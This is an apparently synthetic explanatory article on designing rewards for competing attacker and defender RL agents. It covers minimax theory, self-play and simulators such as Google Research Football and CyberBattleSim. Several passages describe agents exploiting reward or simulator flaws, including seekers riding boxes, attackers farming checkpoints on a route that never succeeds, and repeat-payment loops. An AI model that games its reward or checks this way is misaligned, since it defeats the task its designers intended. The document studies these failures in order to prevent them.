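# Reward design for training attackers and defenders in zero-sum games

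## Two opposed learners and the rewards that train them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. In the simplest case, a single program learns in an environment with fixed rules. Researchers also train two learners against each other, such as a chess program against a copy of itself, or a program that attacks a simulated computer network against one that defends it.

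The designer has to specify a reward for each learner. The obvious choice for the attacker is a reward for a successful attack, perhaps with smaller rewards for partial progress. The defender's reward is less obvious, because some environments define a reward only for the attacker. In that case, designers commonly give the defender the attacker's reward with its sign reversed. Whether the two learners learn what the designer intended depends partly on the learning algorithms and partly on the game.

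### One learner

An *agent* is whatever makes the decisions. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) describes the standard loop. At each time step, the agent observes the *state* of its environment, which in a network might be a list of the machines an intruder controls, and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and gives the agent a reward. The agent's *policy* assigns a probability to each available action in every state. Game theorists call this a strategy. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end state or a step limit.

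What the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, its total reward over an episode, or strictly the expected return, since chance plays a part. Most work discounts later rewards:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward that arrives after 20 steps counts for about 36% as much as an immediate one. $1-\gamma$ can also be read as the probability that the episode ends after any given step. Albrecht and colleagues stress that $\gamma$ is part of the problem definition. Changing it gives the agent a different objective, even if the designer only wanted training to run more smoothly.

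*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of a corridor of three cells. Each step to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The only reward is 1 for entering the right-hand cell, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. From the middle cell, the expected return $V$ satisfies $V = 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times V$, which gives 0.976. From the left-hand cell, it is 0.857. The agent is certain to reach the right-hand cell eventually from either position, so the difference is due entirely to discounting over the longer delay.

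Policy-gradient methods are a common way to train a learner on such rewards. The policy is a neural network whose parameters determine the probability of each action. The network plays a batch of episodes, and the training program calculates each action's *advantage*, which is the return that followed the action minus a running estimate of the usual return from that state. The program then adjusts the parameters to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which researchers at OpenAI published in 2017, discourages large updates. Once an update has changed an action's probability by more than a set ratio, often 20%, the objective gives no further credit for moving it in the same direction, so one lucky batch cannot overturn the policy. Because these updates depend only on the numerical rewards, the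 network learns almost nothing from a batch in which every episode ends with the same return. This is one reason learning is slow when rewards are rare and come at the end of a long task.

### Two learners

The single-agent model can only treat an opponent as part of the environment, with fixed behavior. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, objected to this and adopted the stochastic game, a model from game theory that Shapley (1953) introduced in *Stochastic Games*. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Machine-learning researchers mostly call it a *Markov game*.

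A two-player Markov game has a set of states and a set of actions for each player. In each state, both players choose an action at the same time. The current state and the two actions determine each player's reward and the probabilities of the next state. Earlier history has no further influence, which is what "Markov" means. With only one player, the model is the single-agent problem.

If the defender's policy never changes, its behavior becomes part of the transition probabilities, and the attacker faces an ordinary single-agent problem. A policy that solves this problem is a *best response*, meaning that no other policy gives the attacker a higher expected return against that defender. There may be more than one. In rock-paper-scissors, every policy is a best response to an opponent who picks each move a third of the time, because every policy has an expected return of zero. Garrido-Merchán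 points out that this reduction to a single-agent problem is exact for a frozen opponent but fails whenever both sides are learning, because each learner's problem changes when the other improves.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing its own policy alone. One can test for this by holding the defender fixed, training a new attacker against it, and checking whether the new attacker earns more than the old one did. The same test is then run with the roles swapped. If both new policies are best responses and neither earns more than the policy it replaced, the original pair is an equilibrium.

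Equilibria often require randomness. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins on a match while the other wins on a mismatch. For any pair of fixed choices, the losing player would win by switching, so the only equilibrium has both players choosing at random with equal odds. An algorithm that can represent only deterministic policies will keep cycling through the four combinations with its opponent.

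### What is special about zero-sum games

In a *zero-sum* game the two rewards always add up to zero, so one side gains exactly what the other loses. A single reward function is enough, because the attacker can maximise it while the defender minimises it. The results below still hold if the two returns always add up to some other constant, because subtracting a constant from one player's return does not change which policies that player prefers. A *general-sum* game places no restriction on the sum of the rewards.

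Write $U(x, y)$ for the attacker's expected return when the attacker plays $x$ and the defender plays $y$. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every zero-sum matrix game, meaning a game with one simultaneous move and finitely many actions,

$$\max_x \min_y U(x,y) \;=\; \min_y \max_x U(x,y).$$

On the left, the attacker announces its policy first and the defender replies with full knowledge of it. On the right, the defender announces first. With deterministic policies, going second is usually an advantage. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who announces "rock" loses to paper. The theorem shows that this advantage disappears when players can announce probabilities and keep the draw secret. The two sides then equal the same number, called the *minimax value* of the game, and the equilibria are exactly the pairs of policies that attain it, as *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and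 Economics* (2018) proves.

There may be many equilibria, but they all have the same value, and the argument for this is short. Suppose $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$ are both equilibria. A defender in equilibrium cannot lower $U$ by switching, and an attacker in equilibrium cannot raise it. Applying these two facts in turn gives

$$U(x_1,y_1) \le U(x_1,y_2) \le U(x_2,y_2) \le U(x_2,y_1) \le U(x_1,y_1).$$

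The chain starts and ends with the same term, so all its terms are equal. *An Ordinal Minimax Theorem* (2014) lists a related property, interchangeability, which means that an attacker from one equilibrium and a defender from another also form an equilibrium. This is convenient in training, because if two separate runs both reach equilibrium, their players can swap opponents without loss.

The other special property is that equilibrium play guarantees a minimum payoff. The first inequality in the chain holds for any defender policy in place of $y_2$, so an attacker who plays its equilibrium policy earns at least the minimax value whatever the defender does. The same holds for the defender with the signs reversed. However, equilibrium play may not exploit a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, it earns zero on average against an opponent who always plays rock.

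Shapley extended the result to games with many states. If the value of every possible next state were known, each pair of actions in the current state would be worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, and the state would be a matrix game with its own minimax value. Shapley's method starts with a guess at all the values, solves the matrix game in each state, replaces the guesses with the results, and repeats. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the values converge to a unique solution when $\gamma$ is below 1. Both players also have optimal policies that depend only on the current state.

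Garrido-Merchán gives an example small enough to work by hand. The players alternate between two states whatever they do. In the first state they play matching pennies, which is worth 0, and in the second they play a matrix game worth 1 to the first player. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the values of the two states satisfy $V_0 = 0.9V_1$ and $V_1 = 1 + 0.9V_0$, so $V_0$ is about 4.74 and $V_1$ about 5.26. He then fixes an arbitrary pair of policies and finds that the first player collects 6.71 from the first state, well above its value of 4.74. The second player was not playing a best response, so this is consistent with the theorem. A high score for the attacker in training may therefore reflect a strong attacker or a weak defender, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

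Littman's own experiment shows how badly such a score can mislead. He built a two-player soccer game on a four-by-five grid, with one point for a goal and a discount factor of 0.9, and trained four policies for a million steps each. Two used ordinary Q-learning, a single-agent method that estimates the value of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The other two used his variant, *minimax-Q*, which instead solves a small matrix game at each update. In each pair, one policy trained against a random player and the other against a second learner of the same kind, an early case of *self-play*. All four won more than 99% of their games against a random opponent. The Q-learner from self-play also won 76% against an opponent Littman had programmed by hand, the best result of the four.

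Littman then froze each policy and trained a challenger to beat it. Against their challengers, the two minimax-Q policies won 35% and 37.5% of games, and the two Q-learning policies won none. Q-learning produces deterministic policies, and in this game every deterministic attack has a perfect defence, which the challengers found. An equilibrium policy should have broken even, so the minimax-Q policies fell short of the guarantee, which he attributed to training that had not yet converged. The theorems establish that a policy with the guarantee exists, but not that a given training run will find it.

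### What general-sum games lack

Equilibria still exist when the two players' rewards do not sum to zero. John Nash proved this for matrix games in 1950, and later work extended it to Markov games. But different equilibria can give a player different payoffs, and an equilibrium policy may guarantee its player little against an opponent who plays differently.

In the textbook example, battle of the sexes, two people want to spend the evening together. Opera together is worth 2 to the first and 1 to the second, football together is worth 1 and 2, and an evening apart is worth nothing to either. Both joint outings are equilibria. There is also a third equilibrium, in which each person randomises and earns only two thirds on average. So even if we know the players reached an equilibrium, the first player's expected return could be 2, 1 or 0.67. Playing one's part in either of the better equilibria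 doesn't guarantee its payoff. The first player goes to the opera in their best equilibrium, but earns nothing if the second player goes to the football, as in the other joint outing.

The first player can guarantee an expected payoff of two thirds against any opponent by choosing opera with probability one third, but that policy is not part of any of the game's three equilibria. In a zero-sum game, a policy that maximizes a player's guaranteed payoff is always an equilibrium policy. For an attacker and a defender, however hostile, the two can differ if part of one side's reward has no matching loss for the other.

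### The reward for the task and the reward for training

In practice, a designer works with two rewards. The *task reward* defines what counts as doing well, and the finished agent should be judged by it. The *training reward* is the number that the learning algorithm receives at each step. The two can be identical but often differ. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, use soccer as an example. A player rewarded only for goals may take a very long time to learn, so a designer adds other rewards along the way. In their notation, each player's reward $R$ becomes $R + F$, where $F$ is the addition. The learners are then playing a different game, whose equilibria may differ from those of the original.

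An *outcome reward* comes once, at the end of the game, and depends on who won. A *checkpoint reward* comes during the game, each time an agent reaches a stage of progress that the designer marked in advance. A network intruder might get checkpoint rewards for compromising a first machine and then obtaining an administrator's password, and the outcome reward for stealing the data. The outcome reward is usually the task reward, or close to it, and the checkpoint rewards are added to help training. But some rewards that come during the game are part of the task itself. For example, if a company loses money for every hour its network is down, that loss is part of the task, even if it is counted many times during the game.

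### An attacker with two routes

Suppose an attacker can enter a network by either of two routes. The direct route passes one checkpoint and then succeeds with probability 0.3. The side route passes three checkpoints and never succeeds. The attacker receives a reward of 1 for success. The defender can either monitor the network, which leaves those figures unchanged, or shut it down, which stops all progress and causes the network's owner a loss of 0.5.

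| | Defender monitors | Defender shuts the network down |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker takes the direct route | One checkpoint, then success with probability 0.3 | No progress; the owner loses 0.5 |
| Attacker takes the side route | Three checkpoints, no chance of success | No progress; the owner loses 0.5 |

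## Training on the final result alone

The simplest outcome reward is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. The learning algorithm has to use this one number to determine which of perhaps several hundred moves should become more likely.

### From one result to many moves

Without discounting, the return after each move equals the final result, so every move in a won game has a return of +1, including blunders. An algorithm could make all the winner's moves more likely and all the loser's moves less likely. This works on average because good moves are more common in won games, but it takes very many games for the effects of rewarding blunders to cancel out.

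Most algorithms therefore train on each move's advantage, which is the final result minus an estimate of that result. The estimate usually comes from a second neural network, the *value network*. If the estimate for a position is 0.6, which corresponds to an 80% chance of winning, the next move's advantage is 0.4 after a win and −1.6 after a loss, so a surprising loss changes the policy much more than an expected win does.

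Suppose the defender monitors, the attacker with two routes picks each half the time, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The expected reward at the start is 0.15, so a success has an advantage of 0.85 and a failure has an advantage of −0.15. The direct route succeeds three times in ten, so its average advantage is 0.3 × 0.85 − 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.15. The side route never succeeds, so its average advantage is −0.15. Training therefore shifts probability towards the direct route, even though most attempts on it fail. The three checkpoints on the side route have no effect because reaching them earns no reward.

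The value network can also judge a move before the game is over. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, start from the quantity

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $V(s_t)$ is the value estimate for the state at step $t$. If all the reward comes at the end and $\gamma = 1$, then $\delta_t$ is just the change in the prediction from one position to the next. A blunder that drops the prediction from 0.6 to −0.2 has a $\delta_t$ of −0.8, even if the opponent later throws the game away. Adding up these changes from a given move to the end of the game cancels all the predictions in between, and leaves the result minus $V(s_t)$, which is the advantage computed above.

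Their method blends the two approaches by weighting later changes less:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and no discounting, the estimate uses the whole result, while with $\lambda = 0$ it uses only the next change in the prediction. At $\lambda = 0.9$, a change 20 moves later counts for about 12% as much as an immediate one.

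### Credit assignment and variance

Working out which actions caused a delayed result is the *credit assignment* problem. It is hard mainly because the player's other moves, the opponent's replies and luck also affect the result, making it a noisy measure of any one action. Schulman and colleagues point out that the variance of the policy update grows with the length of the game.

If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, a move that raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51% raises the expected result by 0.02, but single results have a standard deviation of about 1. Using results alone, it would take about 20,000 games with the move and 20,000 without it to make that difference twice its standard error.

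A lower $\lambda$ reduces this noise but makes the update depend more on predictions that may be wrong, which introduces bias. Schulman and colleagues consider bias the worse problem because it can lead training to a poor solution however much data there is. *RUDDER* (2018) describes the same trade-off for delayed rewards. When an algorithm corrects each prediction using only the next one, information about the result spreads slowly from the last move back to the opening. Training on the full result updates the predictions for every move at once, but with higher variance.

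Discounting is another way to reduce noise, but in long games it can also remove the signal. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a final reward 700 steps away is multiplied by $0.99^{700}$, or about 0.0009. With a factor of 0.999, it is multiplied by about 0.50. As a rule of thumb, an action's effects count for little if they arrive much more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps later, which is 100 steps in the first case and 1,000 in the second. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used no discounting to train an agent for a strategy game whose self-play games last about 730 turns on average.

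Discounting also changes which strategy is best. If an attacker earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, with $\gamma = 0.99$, success is worth 0.61 at step 50 and 0.37 at step 100. A gamble at step 50 therefore has a higher expected return than a certain success at step 100 whenever the gamble has more than about a 61% chance of working.

### When every attempt fails

Training on the final result alone assumes that some episodes end differently from others. Suppose an attack needs ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time. An attacker that picks at random succeeds with probability $1/4^{10}$, or once in 1,048,576 episodes. A batch of 10,000 episodes has about a 99% chance of containing no success at all. The network learns almost nothing from such a batch, because every episode has the same return.

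Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish sparse rewards from delayed ones. Actions may often affect the result when the reward is delayed, though only later, whereas with a sparse reward the result is the same whatever the agent does, except in rare cases. In their example, an agent in a room must pick up a key to open a door with a reward behind it. Credit assignment can help only after exploration has produced a first success by luck. They consider it an open question how often successes must occur before a given method starts to learn from them.

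The start of training is the hard part, and progress can be very fast once successes appear. If the attacker's chance of making each of ten choices correctly rises from 25% to 50%, the whole attack works once in 1,024 episodes. At 90%, it works about once in three.

### Why self-play helps in symmetric games

In a symmetric game such as chess, both players have the same pieces and the same goal. Two beginners play badly, but one of them still wins unless the game is a draw. Each batch of games therefore contains about as many wins as losses, and the learner can compare the moves that preceded each.

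The result is also most informative when the players are equal. If a player wins with probability $p$ and there are no draws, the variance of a ±1 result is $4p(1-p)$, which peaks at 1 when $p$ is one half. For the random attacker above, it is about 0.000004. Variance made credit assignment harder in the previous calculations, but a result that never varies gives no information about which actions were better. Training against a copy of the learner keeps $p$ near one half throughout, since the opponent improves at the same rate. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) calls self-play a natural curriculum for this reason.

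Even in a symmetric game, the final result alone is not enough to train on if untrained players cannot finish the game. Straka and colleagues used Generals.io, in which players expand across a grid they can only partly see and win by capturing the opponent's base. Random players rarely manage this on a full-size map, and both sides get a reward of zero if a game reaches 2,048 turns. Straka and colleagues therefore started training with the bases only 2 to 6 cells apart. They moved the bases further apart whenever the agent won at least 60% of 512 test games against a random player, ending at 17 to 28 cells. The reward stayed the same throughout.

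### Why attack and defence are different

When both sides are unskilled, the attacker fails and the defender wins by default. If the attack needs the ten correct choices, the attacker receives −1 and the defender +1 in almost every episode. The value networks learn to predict these results, and neither side learns anything more. The defender's wins are not evidence of skill, because it would have won by doing nothing.

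The imbalance can also return later in training. Suppose the attacker has a 50% chance of making each choice correctly, and the defender then learns to cut that to 40%. The attack now works about once in 9,500 episodes instead of once in 1,024, so a modest improvement by the defender has removed most of the successes that both sides were learning from. Conversely, the attacker can become so strong that no change in the defender's behaviour affects the result.

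*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) examines a related problem in a game where a challenger sets tasks and a solver attempts them. The challenger's expected reward is highest when the solver succeeds about 20% of the time, which should produce a mix of successes and failures. The paper shows that a sufficiently capable challenger still has strategies that leave the solver learning nothing useful. According to the paper, self-play in Go and chess should instead keep working, given enough computing power and a large enough model.

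One remedy is to keep the outcome reward but change where episodes start, as in Generals.io. If the simulator can start an episode after nine of the ten correct choices, a random attacker succeeds a quarter of the time. Once the attacker has learned the last choice, training can start one choice earlier, and so on. The defender also benefits, because it now sometimes loses. However, it sees only the late stages of attacks at first, and may have to learn early detection separately. The more common remedy is to reward the attacker for each stage it reaches.

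### What outcome rewards have produced

The best-known examples are two DeepMind programs, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. AlphaGo Zero learned Go through self-play, using only wins and losses as its reward. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to other games with AlphaZero, which scored a loss as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1. AlphaZero did not use the handcrafted scores for things like captured pieces and king safety that earlier chess programs relied on.

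AlphaZero learns from the final result without the advantage calculation above. After each game, training adjusts the value network's prediction for every position towards the result. Before each move, a search of 800 simulated continuations uses those predictions to find promising moves, and training then makes the policy imitate the search. The result therefore changes the value estimates first, then the search, then the policy. After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, and it later played 100 games against Stockfish without losing. During self-play, it rediscovered the 12 most common human openings.

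Hide-and-seek, which Baker and colleagues at OpenAI built in a simulated physical world, is closer to attack and defence. An episode lasts 240 steps, and the first 40% is a preparation phase with no reward, during which the seekers cannot move. At each later step, the hiders receive +1 if all of them are hidden and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. An agent that strays too far from the play area receives −10. Agents are therefore rewarded during the game rather than only at the end, but only for the objective itself and not for building a shelter or moving a box.

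At first, the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and 10 million episodes later the hiders were locking the ramps at the edge of the play area. By 380 million episodes, the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter, which surprised the researchers. This worked because the simulator let an agent push itself along while holding the box beneath it. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built.

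Frequent rewards probably helped. Even an unskilled seeker sees an unskilled hider on some steps and not others, so returns varied from the start, which would not happen in the ten-choice attack. Training still took 132 million episodes to reach the ramp defence with the standard settings, and runs with much smaller batches never converged.

More recent systems have used outcome rewards in longer games with hidden information. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a game often lasts hundreds of moves. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepMind's earlier program for the game and notes that there is "no obvious link between action and outcome". In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues trained a program called Ataraxos with a reward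 of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Training cost less than $8,000, and Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss.

Ataraxos has one network for arranging the pieces and another for moving them, and the two work best with different advantage estimates. The arrangement network learns from full game results, even though it makes its last decision before the first move. The move network learns from a blend of results and predictions. Sokota and colleagues also discarded moves whose estimated advantage was close to zero, which made each round of training about 2.5 times faster and improved learning per game. In 2026, Straka and colleagues reached superhuman play in Generals.io using only a final reward of +1 or −1, so training on the final result can work even in games of several hundred steps.

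### What the result leaves out

An outcome reward defines winning and leaves the method open, which is its main merit. The designer does not need to know how to win and cannot accidentally reward a bad plan along the way. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives the example of Libratus, a program that beat champion poker players in 2017 with very large bets that were not then part of top-level play. The same freedom also lets agents exploit a flaw in the rules or the simulator, as the box-riding seekers did.

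An outcome reward also treats all wins the same. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) points out that AlphaZero has no explicit incentive to win by more points in Go or in fewer moves in chess. In a network attack, stealing one file would earn the same reward as stealing the whole database if both count as success. The reward doesn't depend on playing style either. When Ataraxos is behind, it stalls and pesters its opponent in ways that some players consider rude. Self-play can also reward a style that works only against the current opponent. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) reports that an earlier Generals.io agent became overly aggressive and easy to exploit.

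Draws and timeouts need care because their score determines how much risk is worth taking. Suppose an attack succeeds 30% of the time and otherwise ends in capture, with rewards of +1 and −1. Attacking then has an expected return of −0.4. If a timeout scores 0, which may seem neutral, the attacker's best policy is never to attack, and the defender has no attacks to practise against. If a timeout counts as a loss for the attacker, waiting earns −1 and attacking is better.

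Even the number of moves allowed without a battle can affect training. The website where Ataraxos played Niemeijer declares a draw after 200 such moves, but Sokota and colleagues got better results by training with a limit of 100, perhaps because it discouraged slow play.

Physical contests can also end in accidents. Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a team of drones to catch another drone, using rewards for the catch and for behaviour along the way. In their evaluation, the target evades successfully if it stays free for 10 seconds. A drone that crashes receives a penalty, but its opponent receives no reward, because otherwise each side could gain reward by forcing the other to crash instead of learning to chase or escape.

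## Paying for progress at checkpoints

A checkpoint reward lets a learner distinguish better attempts from worse ones long before it can finish its task. Suppose the attacker that needs ten correct choices in a row earns 0.1 for each one before its first mistake. In 10,000 episodes, an attacker that picks at random among the four options gets the first choice right about 2,500 times and the first two right about 625 times, although it almost never completes the attack. Training can make the correct first choice more likely straight away. The attacker then faces the second choice more often, and so on along the chain.

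Checkpoint rewards require the designer to decide in advance what counts as progress. The designer has to choose where to place the checkpoints, how much reward each one gives, whether an agent can collect it more than once, and whether an agent that later loses progress also loses reward. Booth, Knox and colleagues note that experts usually design such rewards through ad hoc trial and error.

### Where checkpoints lie and how much they pay

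Checkpoints help most when an unskilled agent can get from one to the next by luck. If the only checkpoint in the ten-choice attack came after the fifth choice, a random attacker would reach it once in 1,024 episodes, or about ten times in the batch. Checkpoints also favour the route they are placed on. An attacker that finds a shortcut around them receives less reward for the same success, unless the designer compensates for the missed checkpoints.

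The attacker with two routes shows what the size of the payment can do. The direct route has one checkpoint and a 30% chance of success, and the side route has three checkpoints and no chance. If success earns 1 and each checkpoint earns $c$, the expected returns while the defender monitors are

$$\text{direct: } c + 0.3 \qquad\qquad \text{side: } 3c.$$

At $c = 0.2$, the direct route earns 0.5 and the side route earns 0.6, so the attacker learns the side route, which never succeeds. At $c = 0.1$, the direct route earns 0.4 and the side route earns 0.3, so it learns the direct route. The preference changes at $c = 0.15$. It depends only on the ratio of the checkpoint reward to the success reward, so if success earned 2 instead of 1, the threshold would be 0.3.

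The reward curve would not show the problem. With $c = 0.2$, an attacker that starts by picking each route half the time at first has an average return of 0.55 and succeeds in 15% of episodes. By the end of training, its average return has risen to 0.6, but it never succeeds.

The payment threshold depends on how good the attacker is. It is 0.15 for a skilled attacker that succeeds 30% of the time on the direct route, but 0.05 for a beginner that succeeds 10% of the time. With $c = 0.1$, the beginner earns 0.2 on the direct route and 0.3 on the side route, so it drifts towards the side route and gets less and less of the practice that would have made the direct route worthwhile. Discounting also lowers the threshold. If the checkpoints come in the first few steps and success comes 50 steps later, a discount factor of 0.99 cuts the value of success to 0.61 and the skilled attacker's threshold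 to about 0.09. Small payments are therefore safer than large ones, but no fixed amount is safe in general unless the extra rewards cancel over the episode, as they do in potential-based shaping.

### Repeat payments and lost ground

A checkpoint that pays every time can be worth more than winning. Suppose a win earns 1 and ends the episode, but the attacker can instead collect 0.1 every ten steps for as long as it likes, starting now. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loop is worth

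$$\frac{0.1}{1 - 0.99^{10}} \approx 1.05,$$

which is slightly more than an immediate win. Without discounting, the loop overtakes the win at the eleventh payment.

The simplest remedy is to reward each checkpoint only once per episode. The environment then has to record which checkpoints the agent has already reached, and the agent's observations should include that record. Otherwise, two situations with identical observations can give different rewards, and the value network cannot distinguish them.

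A similar problem arises if the defender can wipe a captured machine and the attacker can then recapture it. If every capture earns a reward, the attacker benefits when the defender keeps wiping the same machine, and could get a higher return against an active defence than against none. If the attacker instead loses 0.1 whenever it loses a machine that earned it 0.1, the cycle is worth nothing, ignoring discounting. A penalty larger than the original reward creates a different problem. If a capture earns 0.1 and a loss subtracts 0.2, the capture has a negative expected reward whenever the defender will retake the machine more than half the time. The attacker will then attempt it only for later rewards, which an untrained attacker hasn't yet found.

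### Two rewards in a football simulator

Google researchers released Google Research Football, a simulator of eleven-a-side football, in 2019. Its SCORING reward is an outcome reward of +1 when the agent's team scores and −1 when it concedes. The CHECKPOINT reward adds smaller rewards for moving the ball towards the opponent's goal. The simulator divides the opponent's half into ten regions by distance from the goal, and the agent earns 0.1 the first time in an episode that its team has the ball in each region, with no penalty for losing the ball. If the team scores, the agent also receives any checkpoint rewards it has not yet collected. The ten checkpoint rewards add up to 1, the same as the reward for a goal.

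Januszewski (2020) observed the extra reward given with a goal in a small test, reported in *What are possible rewards when checkpoints are enabled?*, a question to the simulator's developers. He ran 32 episodes of random play in a practice scenario that starts close to an empty goal. Four single steps gave a reward of 2.0, for a goal plus all ten regions, and one gave 1.1, for a goal plus the last region.

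Januszewski had written because the checkpoint rewards looked inconsistent. The agent starts beyond most of the regions, so he expected it to collect 0.9 immediately, whatever its first move. Instead, some first moves earned 0.9 only occasionally and others earned nothing. Anton Raichuk, one of the developers, traced this to backward passes. The simulator checks possession every 100 milliseconds, and if a pass starts between two checks, the passer has the ball at neither. Raichuk leaned towards leaving the rule alone because fixing it would have meant publishing a new version and rerunning all the experiments. The error was small, but it shows that a checkpoint reward depends on detecting progress correctly, which is often harder than detecting a goal.

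In the original experiments, the checkpoint rewards sped up training considerably for policy-gradient agents and made little difference to an agent that learned action values. Those results are now mainly of historical interest, because the agents controlled one player at a time against the simulator's built-in opponents, and Song, Jiang and colleagues describe how researchers have since turned to multi-agent play. The checkpoint rule is still in use. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the ten rewards of 0.1 to a scenario in which the agent starts with the ball, three defenders chase it and two more stand between it and the goal. An episode lasts at most 200 steps and ends early if someone scores or the agent loses the ball.

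In a short scenario like that, even this careful rule can favour harmless progress over a real chance to score. Suppose the agent has collected the rewards for five of the ten regions and can shoot at once, with probability $p$ of scoring, and a miss ends the episode. A goal would earn 1 plus the five uncollected rewards of 0.1 each, so the shot is worth $1.5p$. If the agent can instead dribble safely through the other five regions, it earns 0.5 even if it never shoots, so it should turn down any shot with less than a one-in-three chance of scoring. Without the extra reward on a goal, that threshold would be one in two, so the extra reward reduces the distortion but does not remove it. The effect is smaller in a full match, because the agent can collect the ten checkpoint rewards only once and after that only goals count.

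The checkpoint rule rewards the team with the ball and gives nothing for defending. Tackles, interceptions and blocked shots affect a team's reward only by preventing the −1 for a goal conceded. The bonus therefore makes attacking easier to learn, but goals are still the only reward signal for learning to defend.

Checkpoint rewards for one team also don't reduce the other team's return. If two learners draw 0–0 and each team has carried the ball through all ten regions, both have a return of 1. The game is zero-sum with the scoring reward alone, but adding the checkpoint reward for both teams makes it general-sum, so the guarantees that come with a minimax value no longer apply.

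### Captured machines in CyberBattleSim

Attackers in network simulators often earn rewards for what they discover and capture. Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021) introduced CyberBattleSim, a simulated company network in which an attacker already controls one machine and tries to spread to others. The attacker cannot see the whole network at first. It can exploit a weakness on a machine it controls, attack another machine remotely, or connect to one, for example with a stolen password. Its reward depends on the value of the machines involved, so a database server is worth more than a test machine.

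*Unveiling the Black Box* (Goel, Moore and colleagues, 2025) defines the attacker's objective as the sum of the values of all the machines it compromises. In the paper's example, a domain controller, which manages accounts and access for a whole network, is worth 100 and a workstation is worth 10. If the attacker's real target is one database, the other machines are only checkpoints, and compromising ten easy workstations earns the same reward as compromising the controller that might lead to the database.

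The sum of the values also doesn't depend on how long the attacker takes. Without discounting or a penalty for each action, all complete captures would receive the same total reward. In a small network that Microsoft used as an illustration, an ideal attacker could take full control in about 20 actions. A human needed about 50 on a first attempt, and an agent acting at random had made about 500 by the point Microsoft showed. Microsoft compared its agents on number of steps as well as total reward.

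CyberBattleSim does penalize some actions. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (Kunz, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) explains that the reward for each step depends on the type of action, its result and the value of the machine, and that impossible actions lose reward. ToyCTF, one of the simulator's standard networks, set the same cost of 1.0 for exploiting every vulnerability. In *Optimal Cyber Attack Strategy Using Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) replaced this with costs of 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 according to severity. With one learning algorithm, the attacker's success rate rose from 5.13% to 10.17%.

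That improvement is hard to attribute to the new costs, because Kim and colleagues also tightened the firewall rules and gave the machines new values. The capturable machines in their network are worth between 130 and 160, and even the least valuable is worth 65 times the highest action cost. A difference of 0.5 or 1 between actions therefore has little effect on which machines are worth attacking.

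Larger penalties can change which machines an attacker approaches. *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (2021) describes networks with fake machines and fake credentials. The attacker receives a penalty of 100 for connecting to a decoy machine, because doing so would alert the defenders, and a penalty of 10 for using a fake credential. Repeating either mistake brings a penalty of only 1. Breaking into a honeypot, a fake machine meant to waste an intruder's time, gives no reward. These penalties represent real setbacks, but they also let the attacker learn immediately during training that it has connected to a decoy, which a real intruder would not.

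C-CyberBattleSim, an extended version of the simulator, lets the designer choose between three goals for the attacker: controlling machines, disrupting them, or discovering the network and stealing its data. The reward is a weighted sum of bonuses minus a weighted sum of penalties:

$$R(o,a) = \sum_j w^B_j B_j(o,a) - \sum_k w^P_k P_k(o,a)$$

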